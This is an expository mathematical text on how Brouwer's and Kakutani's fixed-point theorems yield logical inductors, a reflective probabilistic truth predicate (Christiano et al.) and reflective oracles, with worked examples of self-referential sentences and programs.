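The market maker is the subroutine that sets each day's prices. It receives a trading strategy as a formula, before any trade takes place, and must choose prices on which the trades will depend. The Fixed Point Lemma of Garrabrant and colleagues shows that, for any strategy T for day n and any given prices on earlier days, there are prices for day n at which T gains nothing in any world, plausible or not.

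To prove this, suppose T trades in k sentences. Every other sentence gets the price 0. The possible price lists V for the k sentences form the cube [0, 1]ᵏ, which is compact and convex. Let T(V)[φ] be the number of shares of φ that T buys at prices V, and define a map on the cube by

fix(V)(φ) = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V)[φ])).

The map adds the number of shares that T wants to the price, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. It is continuous because T is continuous and because taking a maximum or minimum preserves continuity. By Brouwer's theorem, some price list V satisfies fix(V) = V. At these prices there are three possibilities for each sentence φ:

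- T buys φ. Then V(φ) + T(V)[φ] is greater than V(φ), and the price can stay the same only if the cut-off at 1 cancels the whole increase. So V(φ) = 1.
- T sells φ. By the same reasoning at the other end, V(φ) = 0.
- T does not trade φ, and V(φ) can be any price.

Let W(φ) be 1 if φ is true in the world W and 0 if it is false. T's gain in W is the sum, over the k sentences, of

T(V)[φ] × (W(φ) − V(φ)).

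If T buys φ, the second factor is W(φ) − 1, which is 0 or −1. If T sells φ, the first factor is negative and the second is W(φ), which is 0 or 1. If T does neither, the term is 0. No term is positive, so T's gain is at most 0, which proves the lemma.

Garrabrant and colleagues remark that it is odd to add a number of shares to a price. This is harmless because the proof uses only the sign of T(V)[φ]. Dividing all of T's orders by a thousand would change the map but not its fixed points. Although there are infinitely many sentences, each strategy mentions only finitely many, so the proof needs only the finite-dimensional version of Brouwer's theorem.

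The lemma involves no logic. It covers even worlds in which φ and "not φ" are both true, so the market maker never has to determine which worlds are plausible. For the same reason, one day's prices need not be coherent as probabilities, and only trading makes them so. For example, if T trades neither φ nor "not φ", both get the price 0.

For example, a strategy might compare the price p of φ with the price q of the logically equivalent sentence "not not φ". It buys q − p shares of φ and p − q shares of "not not φ", so it buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. The map then swaps the two prices, giving φ the price p + (q − p) = q and "not not φ" the price q + (p − q) = p. Its fixed points are all the pairs with p = q, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so this strategy forces the two prices to be equal but doesn't determine their shared value.

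### One sentence, with numbers

If the market prices only one sentence, the price list is a single number p, and T is a demand curve that gives the trader's demand at each price. The map is fix(p) = p + T(p), except that results below 0 are set to 0 and results above 1 are set to 1.

| Shares bought at price p | fix(p) | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 − 2p | 1.2 − p, or 1 if p is below 0.2 | 0.6 |
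| always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| always −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if p < 0.5, otherwise −1 | 1 if p < 0.5, otherwise 0 | none |
| 1 up to 0.49, −1 from 0.51, a straight line between | falls steeply from 1 to 0 around 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, demand is 0 at p = 0.6, so the trader neither buys nor sells. Applying the map repeatedly from 0.3 does not find this price, because the result alternates between 0.9 and 0.3 forever. The map therefore does not model how a market would approach equilibrium over time. The proof only needs it to have a fixed point.

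A trader that always buys one share drives the price to 1, where it pays a dollar for a share worth at most a dollar. A trader that always sells drives the price to 0 and receives nothing for its shares.

The strategy in the fourth row has the same jump as the contrarian device, and the lemma fails for it. At any price below 0.5, the strategy buys a share and gains more than 50 cents if the sentence is true. At any price of 0.5 or more, it sells a share and gains at least 50 cents if the sentence is false. The market maker therefore cannot hold the strategy's possible gain below 50 cents.

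The strategy in the last row smooths the jump. Between 0.49 and 0.51 it buys 50 − 100p shares, which is 0 at p = 0.5, so a fixed point exists again. A trader may make the sloping part arbitrarily narrow, and narrower each day, but not vertical. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how precisely a trader can read prices.

The proof that the price of every sentence converges shows that a trader loses little by smoothing its strategy. Suppose a price keeps falling below p − ε and rising above p + ε forever. A trader that bought a share at each low and sold it at each high would make more than 2ε per round, but its strategy would be discontinuous. The continuous version starts buying when the price falls below p − ε/2 and holds a full share by the time the price reaches p − ε. It sells just as gradually, starting at p + ε/2. It never holds more than one share and still makes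 at least ε per round, which is enough to exploit the market.

### In what sense the market clears

When a fixed-point price lies strictly between 0 and 1, net demand is 0, so the market clears in the usual sense that buyers want exactly as many shares as sellers offer. At a price of 1 the strategy may still buy, and at 0 it may still sell. The market maker takes the other side of these trades, on which it cannot lose money.

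Traders may trade a lot even when the net demand is 0. For example, the demand 1.2 − 2p could be the sum of an optimist's 1 − p and a pessimist's 0.2 − p. At the price 0.6, the optimist buys 0.4 shares and the pessimist sells 0.4. One of them will profit at the other's expense, which the lemma allows because it limits only their combined gain.

*Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* shows that supply and demand can be made to match at every price. For any sequence of prices that a trader T cannot exploit, it adds a trader M that always does the opposite of T, so that their holdings sum to zero. If M had unlimited money, this would work for any prices. With a finite budget, M goes broke if T's gains are unbounded, but can trade forever if T's gains have an upper bound and the budget is large enough. The same argument works for all efficient traders together, so the prices of every logical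 inductor are also the prices of some market in which supply meets demand. A reader notes in a comment on the post that the original construction has no such counterparty, only one large trader facing the market maker.

### From one trader to all of them

With a single trader, the market maker searches lists of fractions, because the exact fixed point may be irrational. It stops when it finds prices at which the trader's strategy for day n gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. Such fractions exist because the strategy's gain varies continuously with the prices and is at most 0 at the fixed point. For the smoothed strategy in the table, a price within about 0.00002 of 0.5 is close enough on day 10. Over all days, the trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ⋯ = 1 dollar, so it does not exploit the market.

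A logical inductor must keep every efficiently computable trader from exploiting it, and there are infinitely many such traders. Garrabrant and colleagues combine them all into one trader and give its strategy to the market maker.

The first step is to list the efficient traders. Each entry pairs a program with a polynomial, and every such pair is on the list. On day n, the program runs for at most the number of steps that the polynomial allows for n. If it does not finish in time, or its output is not a trading strategy, it trades nothing that day. This limit avoids the need to check whether a program runs in polynomial time, which no program can do in general. The resulting list contains all the efficient traders and only those.

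Adding up the listed traders' orders with shrinking weights is not enough to prevent exploitation, because one trader's losses can offset another's gains. Suppose trader A buys one share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day and has weight 1/2, while trader B sells two shares every day and has weight 1/4. Their weighted orders cancel, so if they were the only traders, the market maker could leave the price at 50 cents forever and A would exploit the market. If B had to stop trading after losing a fixed sum, A's orders would then push the price to $1.

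Budgeter is the subroutine that imposes such a limit. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars. If the trader's net worth has ever fallen to −b or below in a world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter cancels all its trades. Otherwise, it scales down the day's trades as far as necessary to keep the trader's net worth from falling below −b in any plausible world. Suppose the budget is 10 dollars and the trader has lost 6 of them so far in some plausible world. If the day's strategy would lose another 8 dollars in that world, Budgeter halves every order. In general, it multiplies the orders by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

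1 / max(1, the day's loss / the money left).

Brouwer's theorem requires the result to still be continuous in the day's prices. The day's loss in a given world depends continuously on those prices, while the money left depends only on earlier prices and is a positive constant when the day begins. Only finitely many worlds need checking, because worlds that agree on the sentences traded so far give the same values, and the minimum of finitely many continuous functions is continuous. The complete shutdown at −b is abrupt, but it also depends only on earlier prices, so it does not make the day's strategy jump as the day's prices vary.

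Budgeter does not affect a trader whose net worth always stays above −b. Every trader that exploits the market has some bound on its losses, so a large enough budget leaves it free to trade as before. The necessary budget differs from trader to trader, and the subroutine TradingFirm therefore includes every trader with every budget b = 1, 2, 3, .... Its strategy is the sum, over all k and b, of

2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × (trader k with budget b),

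where trader k starts on day k. The weights add up to 1. The sum is infinite, but a program can compute it. On day n only the first n traders have started. There is also a computable bound on how much each of them could have lost by then, and all budgets above that bound give the same strategy.

Suppose some efficient trader exploits the market. It appears on the list as trader k for some k. Missing the days before day k changes its net worth by only a finite amount, so it still exploits the market if its budget b is large enough. Even if every other trader in the firm loses its entire budget, the firm loses at most 2 dollars on them, because the sum of b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b is 2. If the exploiting trader's net worth is w, the firm's is therefore at least 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇw − 2. This bound has a lower limit but no upper limit as w varies over time, so the firm exploits the market too.

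On each day n, the full algorithm runs the two subroutines in turn. TradingFirm outputs a strategy based on past prices, and the market maker then finds prices at which that strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. TradingFirm uses these prices, along with the earlier ones, the next day. Its total gain stays below 1 dollar, so it does not exploit the market. It follows that no efficient trader does, and the prices form a logical inductor.

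Combining the two bounds on the firm's net worth gives 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇw − 2 < 1, so trader k with budget b can never be worth more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. With a budget of 5 dollars, the limit is 768 dollars for trader 3 and about 10³² dollars for trader 100. The criterion rules out unbounded profits but allows any finite profit, and a pattern that only traders far down the list can detect may remain mispriced for a very long time.

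### Sentences about their own price

Choose a number p between 0 and 1, such as 0.8. For each day n, let χₙ be a sentence provably equivalent to the statement that its own price on day n is below p. Diagonalization provides such sentences, and the earlier one about a price below 50 cents is the case p = 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues proved, in their paradox resistance theorem, that the price of χₙ on day n tends to p as n grows.

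This follows from a more general theorem, but we can also describe traders that would exploit any other behaviour. Suppose the day-n price of χₙ is below p − ε on infinitely many days, for some positive ε. A trader can buy χₙ when its price is below p, with an order that grows from nothing at p to full size at p − 1/n. Whenever it buys, the price is below p, so χₙ is true and each share eventually makes a profit of more than 1 − p. Until the deductive process settles χₙ, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, so the trader never holds more than one share in total of unsettled sentences. It can tell when it is free to buy more by running the deductive process for a limited time each day. Since the price is below p − ε on infinitely many days, the trader's profits grow without limit, while its possible loss never exceeds a dollar.

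If the price is above p + ε on infinitely many days, a similar trader can sell. Every sentence it sells is false, and it makes a profit of more than p on each share. Neither trader can succeed against a logical inductor, so the price must converge to p.

Each χₙ is either true or false, and anyone can find out which by computing its day-n price precisely enough. When p = 0.8, the price must settle so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can determine which side it is on. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the proportion of true sentences among χ₁, ..., χₙ repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 0.8. The price therefore behaves like a well-calibrated probability, although the sentences are not random. The theorem describes only the limit, so it does not give a day by which the price must be close to p.

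Continuity also affects how a logical inductor's current prices relate to its later ones. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of self-trust, which is roughly the property that a sentence's current probability, given that its later price will be at least 0.5, is at least 0.5. In their version, the condition on the later price takes effect gradually. With a sharp threshold, the property fails for a sentence that is true if and only if its own later price is below 0.5, because a later price of 0.5 or more would make the sentence false.

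### Other ways to run the market

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that, instead of smoothing jumps in their demand, traders could submit upper hemicontinuous relations, which give a set of acceptable trades at each price. For example, a trader could buy one share when the price is below 0.5, sell one when it is above 0.5, and accept anything between those two trades at exactly 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues do not work out the details, but Kakutani's theorem gives the necessary prices by an argument like Nash's first proof.

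Suppose the sets of acceptable trades are non-empty and convex, have a closed graph, and all lie in one bounded box. For a price list V and a trade t from the box, let F(V, t) be the set of all pairs (V′, t′) such that t′ is acceptable at prices V, and V′ makes t as expensive as possible. The most expensive prices for t are 1 for every sentence it buys, 0 for every sentence it sells, and anything from 0 to 1 for the rest. These price lists form a convex set, and F also satisfies the other conditions of Kakutani's theorem. At a fixed point (V, t), the trade t is acceptable at prices V, and it buys only at 1 and sells only at 0, so it gains nothing in any world, as in the Fixed Point Lemma. In the example, the fixed point is a price of 0.5 and a trade of 0 shares.

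This version lets a trader react to an exact threshold, but the trader no longer controls what it trades there. It can also make the market maker's search for suitable rational prices run forever. For example, a strategy might buy one share if p² is below 1/2 and sell one if p² is above 1/2. The only price that works is 1/√2, or about 0.707, which is irrational. At rational prices slightly below it, the strategy gains about 29 cents if the sentence is true, and at rational prices slightly above it, about 71 cents if the sentence is false. A continuous strategy avoids this problem because it trades very little near such a price.

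Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest hiding the prices from the traders and letting them draw random truth values for a sentence, each true with probability equal to the sentence's price. This sampling makes a trader's average trade vary continuously with the price, as long as the trader makes only a limited number of draws.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, propose a market that does not need Brouwer's theorem. They observe that the original market needs the theorem because a trader's demand for one sentence may depend on the prices of all the others. In their market, traders submit a separate schedule for each sentence, in which demand never rises with the price. Each price is then the point where a single non-increasing function reaches zero, and bisection can locate it. The strategy that trades φ against "not not φ" is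 no longer possible in its original form, because a trader has to estimate the day's price of one sentence to set its schedule for the other. Related prices therefore become consistent through trading over many days rather than through one calculation of all the prices.

However, the schedules are step functions, which can jump past zero without equaling it. The strategy that buys below 0.5 and sells at 0.5 or above does this. Stock exchanges handle such jumps by executing only some of the orders at the crossing price. This amounts to filling in the jump, as Kakutani's theorem requires, and it is easy to do in one dimension.

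The proposal also redefines shares. A share in "some number has property P" is an option to exchange it for a share in "at least one of these numbers has property P", for any finite list of numbers the holder chooses. A share in "every number has property P" works the other way round, with the opponent choosing the list. Each sentence becomes a game between a player who tries to verify it and one who tries to falsify it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that every price converges, and that the limit is 1 if the verifier has a computable winning strategy and 0 if the falsifier has one. The results do not determine the limit when neither player has such a strategy.

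## How Kakutani's theorem yields a probabilistic truth predicate

A logical inductor's price for a sentence about its own price is accurate only in the limit. An earlier construction gives every sentence a fixed probability, and what it implies about its own probabilities is accurate to within an infinitely small error. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász described it in 2013 in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* and used Kakutani's theorem to prove that it exists. They wanted a way around Alfred Tarski's 1930s theorem about truth.

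### Tarski's theorem

Let 'φ' be the number that encodes the sentence φ. A truth predicate for a theory would be a formula True(x) such that the theory proves

φ ↔ True('φ')

for every sentence φ in its own language. Tarski's theorem is that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic has one. Diagonalization gives a sentence G, the liar, for which the theory proves G ↔ not True('G'). If True were a truth predicate, the theory would also prove G ↔ True('G'), and the two together are a contradiction.

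A truth predicate would let a theory express in one sentence that everything it proves is true. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) explains that a theory can express this only for classes of sentences whose truth it can define, and that by Tarski's theorem it cannot define truth for all its sentences.

*Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, a 2013 post by MIRI, the research institute that hosted the work, quotes the usual responses. One is to define truth for a language only in a second, richer language. Another is to accept that the liar is neither true nor false, but then many harmless sentences also lack a truth value, and the language has no predicate to identify them. *How to express self-referential probability* applies this second approach to probability, where we may know only that a sentence's probability is between 0 and 1, inclusive.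 Christiano and colleagues instead give every sentence a definite probability and allow a very small error in what the theory can express about it.

### The reflection principle

Let T be a consistent theory that includes arithmetic and the rational numbers, such as set theory. We add a new symbol Pr to its language, where Pr('φ') stands for the probability of φ. T has no axioms about Pr, so the symbol has no meaning yet. Let P be a function that assigns a probability to every sentence of the extended language, including sentences that contain Pr. The equation P(φ) = 0.7 is a statement about this function, while Pr('φ') = 0.7 is a sentence of the extended language, so P assigns it a probability too.

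The reflection principle connects the two. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr('φ') < b) = 1.

If P(φ) = 0.7, for example, the sentence 0.69 < Pr('φ') < 0.71 has probability 1, and so does 0.6999 < Pr('φ') < 0.7001. The principle does not imply that Pr('φ') = 0.7 has probability 1.

The principle also implies a converse. If a ≤ Pr('φ') ≤ b has positive probability, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. Otherwise P(φ) would lie in some open interval outside [a, b], and by the principle Pr('φ') would lie there too with probability 1.

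### "My probability is below p"

Let p be a rational number between 0 and 1, and let G be a sentence for which T proves G ↔ Pr('G') < p. The reflection principle determines the probability of G.

- Suppose P(G) < p. Then P(G) lies between −1 and p, so the sentence Pr('G') < p has probability 1. This sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which is not below p.
- Suppose P(G) > p. Then P(G) lies between p and 2, so the sentence Pr('G') > p has probability 1. This contradicts G, so P(G) = 0, which is not above p.

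The only remaining value, P(G) = p, causes no contradiction because any open interval that contains p also contains numbers on both sides of p. If p = 0.3, Pr('G') is certain to lie between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but the probability that it is below 0.3 is only 0.3.

Closed intervals would rule out this last possibility too. If P(G) = 0.3, then P(G) lies in both [0.2, 0.3] and [0.3, 0.4], so Pr('G') would have to equal 0.3 with probability 1. G would then be false with probability 1, so P(G) would be 0, which contradicts P(G) = 0.3. Therefore, no function P can satisfy the principle for closed intervals.

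### The space of coherent assignments

The argument so far assumes that P exists. To prove it with Kakutani's theorem, we need a compact convex set of candidates. The candidates are the coherent assignments, the functions P from sentences to [0, 1] that meet three conditions:

- P(φ) = 1 if T proves φ.
- P(φ) = P(ψ) if T proves that φ and ψ are equivalent.
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for all φ and ψ.

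Readers of *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth*, an online guide to the paper, argued that the draft needed the second condition and had left it out.

Any coherent assignment is a weighted mixture of complete theories, each of which contains every sentence or its negation. We can draw a theory from this mixture by going through the sentences in order and tossing a biased coin for each. Suppose P(φ) = 0.6 and P(φ and ψ) = 0.45. We accept φ with probability 0.6, and if we accept it, we then accept ψ with probability 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. Continuing forever gives a complete, consistent theory that contains any given sentence θ with probability P(θ).

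Let A be the set of all coherent assignments. Since T is consistent, it has a complete consistent extension, and giving 1 to the sentences in it and 0 to all others is coherent, so A is not empty. Averaging two assignments preserves all three conditions, so A is convex. Each condition is an equation between at most three coordinates, so it also holds for limits in the product topology. A is therefore closed in the compact space [0, 1]^ℕ, so it is compact.

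### Checking Kakutani's conditions

For P in A, let F(P) be the set of all Q in A such that Q(a < Pr('φ') < b) = 1 whenever a < P(φ) < b. Under Q, the symbol Pr describes P, though Q may be quite different from P. A fixed point is a P in F(P), so under P the symbol Pr describes P itself, which is exactly the reflection principle.

For example, for the sentence G with p = 0.3, every Q in F(P) has Q(G) = 1 if P(G) = 0.2, and Q(G) = 0 if P(G) = 0.5. If P(G) = 0.3, Q(G) can be any value from 0 to 1. This is the same filled jump as in the contrarian device, but with the threshold at 0.3 instead of 1/2.

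**F(P) is non-empty.** We need T to be consistent with all the sentences a < Pr('φ') < b that describe P. By the compactness theorem of logic, it is enough to check finitely many at a time. Finitely many such sentences confine finitely many values of Pr to open intervals, and we can choose a rational number in each. T has no axioms about Pr that could rule out these choices. T together with all the sentences describing P is therefore consistent, and any complete extension of this theory gives a Q in F(P).

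**F(P) is convex.** If two assignments both give a sentence probability 1, so does any average of them.

**The graph is closed.** Suppose Pₖ converges to P, Qₖ converges to Q, and Qₖ is in F(Pₖ) for every k. If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₖ(φ) < b for all large k, because the interval is open. So Qₖ(a < Pr('φ') < b) = 1 for all large k, and taking the limit gives Q(a < Pr('φ') < b) = 1.

Closed intervals would break this last step. Suppose Pₖ(φ) = 1/2 + 1/k, so that P(φ) = 1/2 in the limit. Every Qₖ then gives probability 1 to Pr('φ') > 1/2, and so does the limit Q. But P(φ) lies in the closed interval [0, 1/2], so Q would also have to give probability 1 to Pr('φ') ≤ 1/2, which is a contradiction.

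Since A is infinite-dimensional, the proof needs Fan and Glicksberg's extension of Kakutani's theorem. The extension gives a P in F(P), and this P satisfies the reflection principle.

### Infinitely small errors

Because the intervals are open, P can assign probability 1 to a false statement about itself, as the case p = 1 shows. Let H be a sentence equivalent to Pr('H') < 1. As before, P(H) cannot be below 1, so P(H) = 1. The sentence Pr('H') < 1 therefore also has probability 1, even though P(H) is exactly 1.

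The reflection principle also gives probability 1 to Pr('H') > 1 − 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3, .... No ordinary number is below 1 and above every 1 − 1/n. The sentences are still consistent, because any finite number of them are, but they are true together only in nonstandard models, which contain infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than 1/n for every ordinary n. In such a model, Pr('H') is less than 1 by an infinitesimal. Christiano considered this a minor drawback, and compared it to programming, where he never relies on exact comparisons between floating-point numbers.

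This defect is called ω-inconsistency. A set of sentences is ω-inconsistent if it implies that some number has a property but also implies, for each particular number, that the number lacks it. For H, the statement "Pr('H') ≤ 1 − 1/n for some n" has probability 1, because T proves that every number below 1 satisfies the inequality for some n. Yet for each particular n, the inequality has probability 0. The Gaifman condition would require the probability of the general statement to be the limit, as N grows, of the probabilities that the inequality holds for some n up to N, which are all 0. No P can therefore satisfy both the Gaifman condition and the reflection principle.

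The Gaifman condition conflicts with definability even without the reflection principle. It forces every true sentence of arithmetic to have probability 1 and every false one probability 0, so an arithmetical definition of the probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* uses this argument to show that no such definition can cover all sentences.

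Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, are less tolerant of ω-inconsistency, which they call "almost as bad as full inconsistency". They study axioms for a probability symbol that applies to sentences containing that symbol. One of their systems includes a form of the Gaifman condition as an axiom and is consistent but ω-inconsistent. They recommend a weaker system that omits this axiom and can be interpreted in the ordinary natural numbers, but it lacks the reflection principle.

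### General statements about P

P satisfies the reflection principle, but it assigns probability 0 to the sentence R, which states that Pr is coherent and that, for all φ, a and b, if a < Pr('φ') < b, then Pr assigns probability 1 to that inequality. R is true if we interpret Pr as P. To show that P(R) = 0, suppose that R holds and Pr('H') < 1. By R, Pr assigns probability 1 to Pr('H') < 1, and hence to the equivalent sentence H, which contradicts Pr('H') < 1. R therefore implies that Pr('H') = 1, which means that H is false. Since P(H) = 1, it follows that P(R) = 0.

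The 2013 paper showed that R cannot have probability 1, and *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* later proved that its probability cannot be positive. The difference matters because an agent could raise a small positive probability for R by conditioning on evidence, but could not raise a probability of 0. The same post reports that P can satisfy the reflection principle and be certain of its own coherence, so only certainty about reflection is ruled out.

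Cieśliński and colleagues find a similar limit in their weaker system. It becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom that if φ has probability 1, then the statement "φ has probability 1" also has probability 1. They point out that this principle might still be true in some models of the system. The contradiction arises only when it is an axiom, because their rules give everything provable probability 1. They also refute the principle that the probability of φ is a, given that φ has probability a. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had thought this principle uncontroversial.

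Allowing a finite error helps with one sentence at a time. For any particular φ, a, b and ε > 0, P is certain that if Pr('φ') lies between a and b, then Pr gives probability above 1 − ε to Pr('φ') lying between a − ε and b + ε. A general statement would need the same ε for all sentences. A commenter on the impossibility post suggests that this fails for small ε, because some functions of limited steepness have no approximate fixed point, but asks others to check the argument. Such functions can exist only on a non-compact space, and [0, 1]^ℕ is non-compact when distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, which is the distance needed to apply one ε to every sentence.

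Another approach weakens the principle itself, requiring only that the expected value of Pr('φ') equal P(φ), so that overestimates and underestimates can cancel. A later argument also uses Kakutani's theorem to construct an assignment that satisfies this version and gives probability 1 to the statement that it does.

### Trust in successors

The goal was a theory that an agent could use to reason about its successors. An agent that relies on proofs has trouble trusting a successor that uses the same axioms. Demski's *Understanding Trust* attributes this to Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and notes Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

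Escaping Löb's theorem does not rule out the procrastination paradox. In this paradox, at least one agent in an endless line must press a button, and each agent presses it unless certain that a later one will. If all of them are certain, nobody presses it. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that a reflective oracle allows this outcome, and reports that Christiano's logic fails in a similar way. Each agent's certainty is consistent with the next one's, and there is no last agent to expose the mistake. The post suggests making very late actions matter very little, so that the agents' payoff is a continuous function of their actions. Some commenters doubt that a failure in an infinite line is very relevant to real agents.

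### From sentences to programs and prices

The same post says that reflective oracles were derived from Christiano's logic. They apply its idea to programs instead of sentences. The probability that a program outputs 1 is an ordinary number, so infinitesimals are unnecessary. P's uncertainty about whether Pr('G') is below p corresponds to the oracle's random answer when a program's probability of outputting 1 is exactly p. The closed-graph check again depends on strict inequalities.

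Three years later, Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors satisfy an approximate reflection principle. If the probability that a logical inductor assigns to a sentence on day n lies inside an interval by a small margin, then on the same day it assigns probability close to 1 to the statement that the sentence's probability lies in that interval. Both the margin and the distance from 1 can shrink to 0 as n grows. Because these errors are finite and shrink over time, a program can compute the probabilities, whereas the proof with Kakutani's theorem gives no method for computing P.

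## How Kakutani's theorem yields a reflective oracle

The proof that reflective oracles exist follows the same plan as the proof for Christiano's logic, but with programs in place of sentences. It needs no formal logic because its rules only relate each program to its next step.

### Queries and the two conditions

A probabilistic oracle machine is a program that can flip a coin with any rational probability of heads and can call an oracle O. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is such a program and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. For now, suppose M halts with probability 1 when run with O, and outputs 0 or 1. The call O(M, p) returns 0 or 1, possibly at random. The answers to separate calls are independent, even when the query is the same, so the probability of the answer 1 to each query completely describes O.

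Fallenstein and colleagues call O reflective if it satisfies two conditions for every query:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

If M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, O may answer 0, answer 1, or choose at random with any probabilities.

A halting oracle is easy to define because whether an ordinary program halts does not depend on the oracle. Here M may call O, so changing O's answers can change the probabilities that those answers describe. The two conditions therefore form a system of constraints on O, and we need a proof that at least one oracle satisfies all of them.

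### Three programs that ask about themselves

Quining, the technique behind the self-printing program in the first section, lets a program use its own source code, so it can call O on itself. In each of the following programs, x is the probability that O answers 1 to the program's query about itself.

| Program | Probability that M outputs 1 | Possible values of x |
|---|---|---|
| M = 1 − O(M, 1/2) | 1 − x | 1/2 |
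| M = 1 − O(M, 0.7) | 1 − x | 0.3 |
| M = O(M, 1/2) | x | 0, 1/2 and 1 |

The first program is the liar, which outputs the opposite of O's answer. If it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, O must answer 1, so the program always outputs 0. If it outputs 1 with probability below 1/2, O must answer 0, so the program always outputs 1. Both cases are contradictions, so the probability that the program outputs 1, which is 1 − x, must be 1/2. Therefore x = 1/2.

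An oracle that never randomizes has x = 0 or x = 1, so it cannot be reflective. Making it more powerful does not help, because the liar can call the more powerful oracle too. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes a similar regress in prediction. For any deterministic oracle, optimally predicting the programs that use it requires a stronger oracle, and programs that use the stronger oracle then require a new predictor.

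The second program is the liar with a threshold of 0.7. By the same argument, it must output 1 with probability exactly 0.7, so x = 0.3. A fair coin would be wrong here, so the right answer at a tie depends on what the program does with it. For a program that just flips a coin with a 0.7 chance of outputting 1, any answer at 0.7 is allowed. At every other threshold, O answers with certainty about both programs, giving 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it.

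The third program copies O's answer. If O always answers 0, the program outputs 1 with probability 0, which is below 1/2, so 0 is correct. Similarly, always answering 1 is correct. O may also answer by flipping a fair coin, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. O cannot answer 1 with probability 1/4, because the program would then output 1 with probability 1/4, and O would have to always answer 0.

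Each of the three values can be part of a complete reflective oracle, as the proof below confirms, so reflective oracles are not unique. The set of reflective oracles is also not convex, since averaging an oracle with x = 0 and one with x = 1/2 gives x = 1/4, which is not one of the three values. Kakutani's theorem allows this because it requires each set F(x) to be convex, but not the set of fixed points. The filled jump for the liar falls from 1 to 0 and crosses the diagonal once, while the one for the copying program rises from 0 to 1 and meets the diagonal at 0, 1/2 and 1.

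### The correspondence

The proof by Fallenstein and colleagues solves for two functions, query and eval. The number query(M, p) is the probability that O answers 1 to the query (M, p), and eval(M) is meant to be the probability that M outputs 1. There are countably many programs and rational thresholds, so we can write each pair (query, eval) as an infinite sequence of numbers in [0, 1]. The space of all such pairs is a copy of [0, 1]^ℕ, which is compact and convex in the product topology.

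Some points of this space are nonsense, such as one that gives eval(M) = 0.9 for a program M that immediately outputs 0. The correspondence F assigns to each point (query, eval) the set of all points (query′, eval′) that obey the following rules.

The rules for eval′ cover only one step of a run at a time. A partly finished run, together with its memory contents, counts as a program, so one step turns a program M into another program N.

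| First step of M | eval′(M) |
|---|---|
| An ordinary step that leads to N | eval(N) |
| A coin flip that leads to N with probability r, otherwise to N′ | r × eval(N) + (1 − r) × eval(N′) |
| A call O(K, p) that leads to N on answer 0 and to N′ on answer 1 | (1 − q) × eval(N) + q × eval(N′), where q = query(K, p) |
| Halting with output 1 | 1 |
| Halting with output 0 | 0 |
| Halting with any other output | any number from 0 to 1 |

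The value of query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) > p and 0 if eval(M) < p, and it can be any number from 0 to 1 if eval(M) = p.

The liar M with threshold 0.7 first calls O(M, 0.7). If the answer is 0, it continues as a program N that outputs 1. If the answer is 1, it continues as a program N′ that outputs 0. (This omits the steps that write out the source code.) At a fixed point, eval(N) = 1 and eval(N′) = 0, so eval(M) = 1 − x, where x = query(M, 0.7). The rule for query requires x = 1 if 1 − x > 0.7 and x = 0 if 1 − x < 0.7, so the only solution is x = 0.3.

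### Checking Kakutani's conditions

**The values of F are non-empty and convex.** Each coordinate of (query′, eval′) has its own rule, which either fixes it at one number in [0, 1] or allows every number in [0, 1]. The set F(query, eval) is therefore a product of single points and copies of [0, 1].

Convexity could fail if the rules ran each program to the end instead of one step ahead. The post *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* gives an example. Let A be a program that flips a fair coin, so that O may answer 1 to the query (A, 1/2) with any probability x. Program B makes this query and chooses move 3 if the answer is 0. If the answer is 1, it makes the query again, then chooses move 1 after a second 1 and move 2 after a 0. The three moves have probabilities x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x. With x = 1 these are 1, 0 and 0, and with x = 1/2 they are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.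 No x produces the average of the two, which is 0.625, 0.125 and 0.25, because x² = 0.625 makes the probability of move 2 about 0.166. In F, eval′ uses the old values of query, so a free choice of query′ at a tie has no effect on it, and free choices are never multiplied together.

**The graph is closed.** Suppose (queryₖ, evalₖ) converges to (query, eval), (query′ₖ, eval′ₖ) converges to (query′, eval′), and (query′ₖ, eval′ₖ) belongs to F(queryₖ, evalₖ) for every k. Each rule that fixes a value of eval′ is an equation between a few coordinates that uses only addition and multiplication, so it still holds in the limit.

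For query′, suppose eval(M) > p. Since evalₖ(M) converges to eval(M), evalₖ(M) > p for all large enough k. For these k, query′ₖ(M, p) = 1, so the limit query′(M, p) is 1. The case eval(M) < p is similar, and if eval(M) = p, any limit is allowed.

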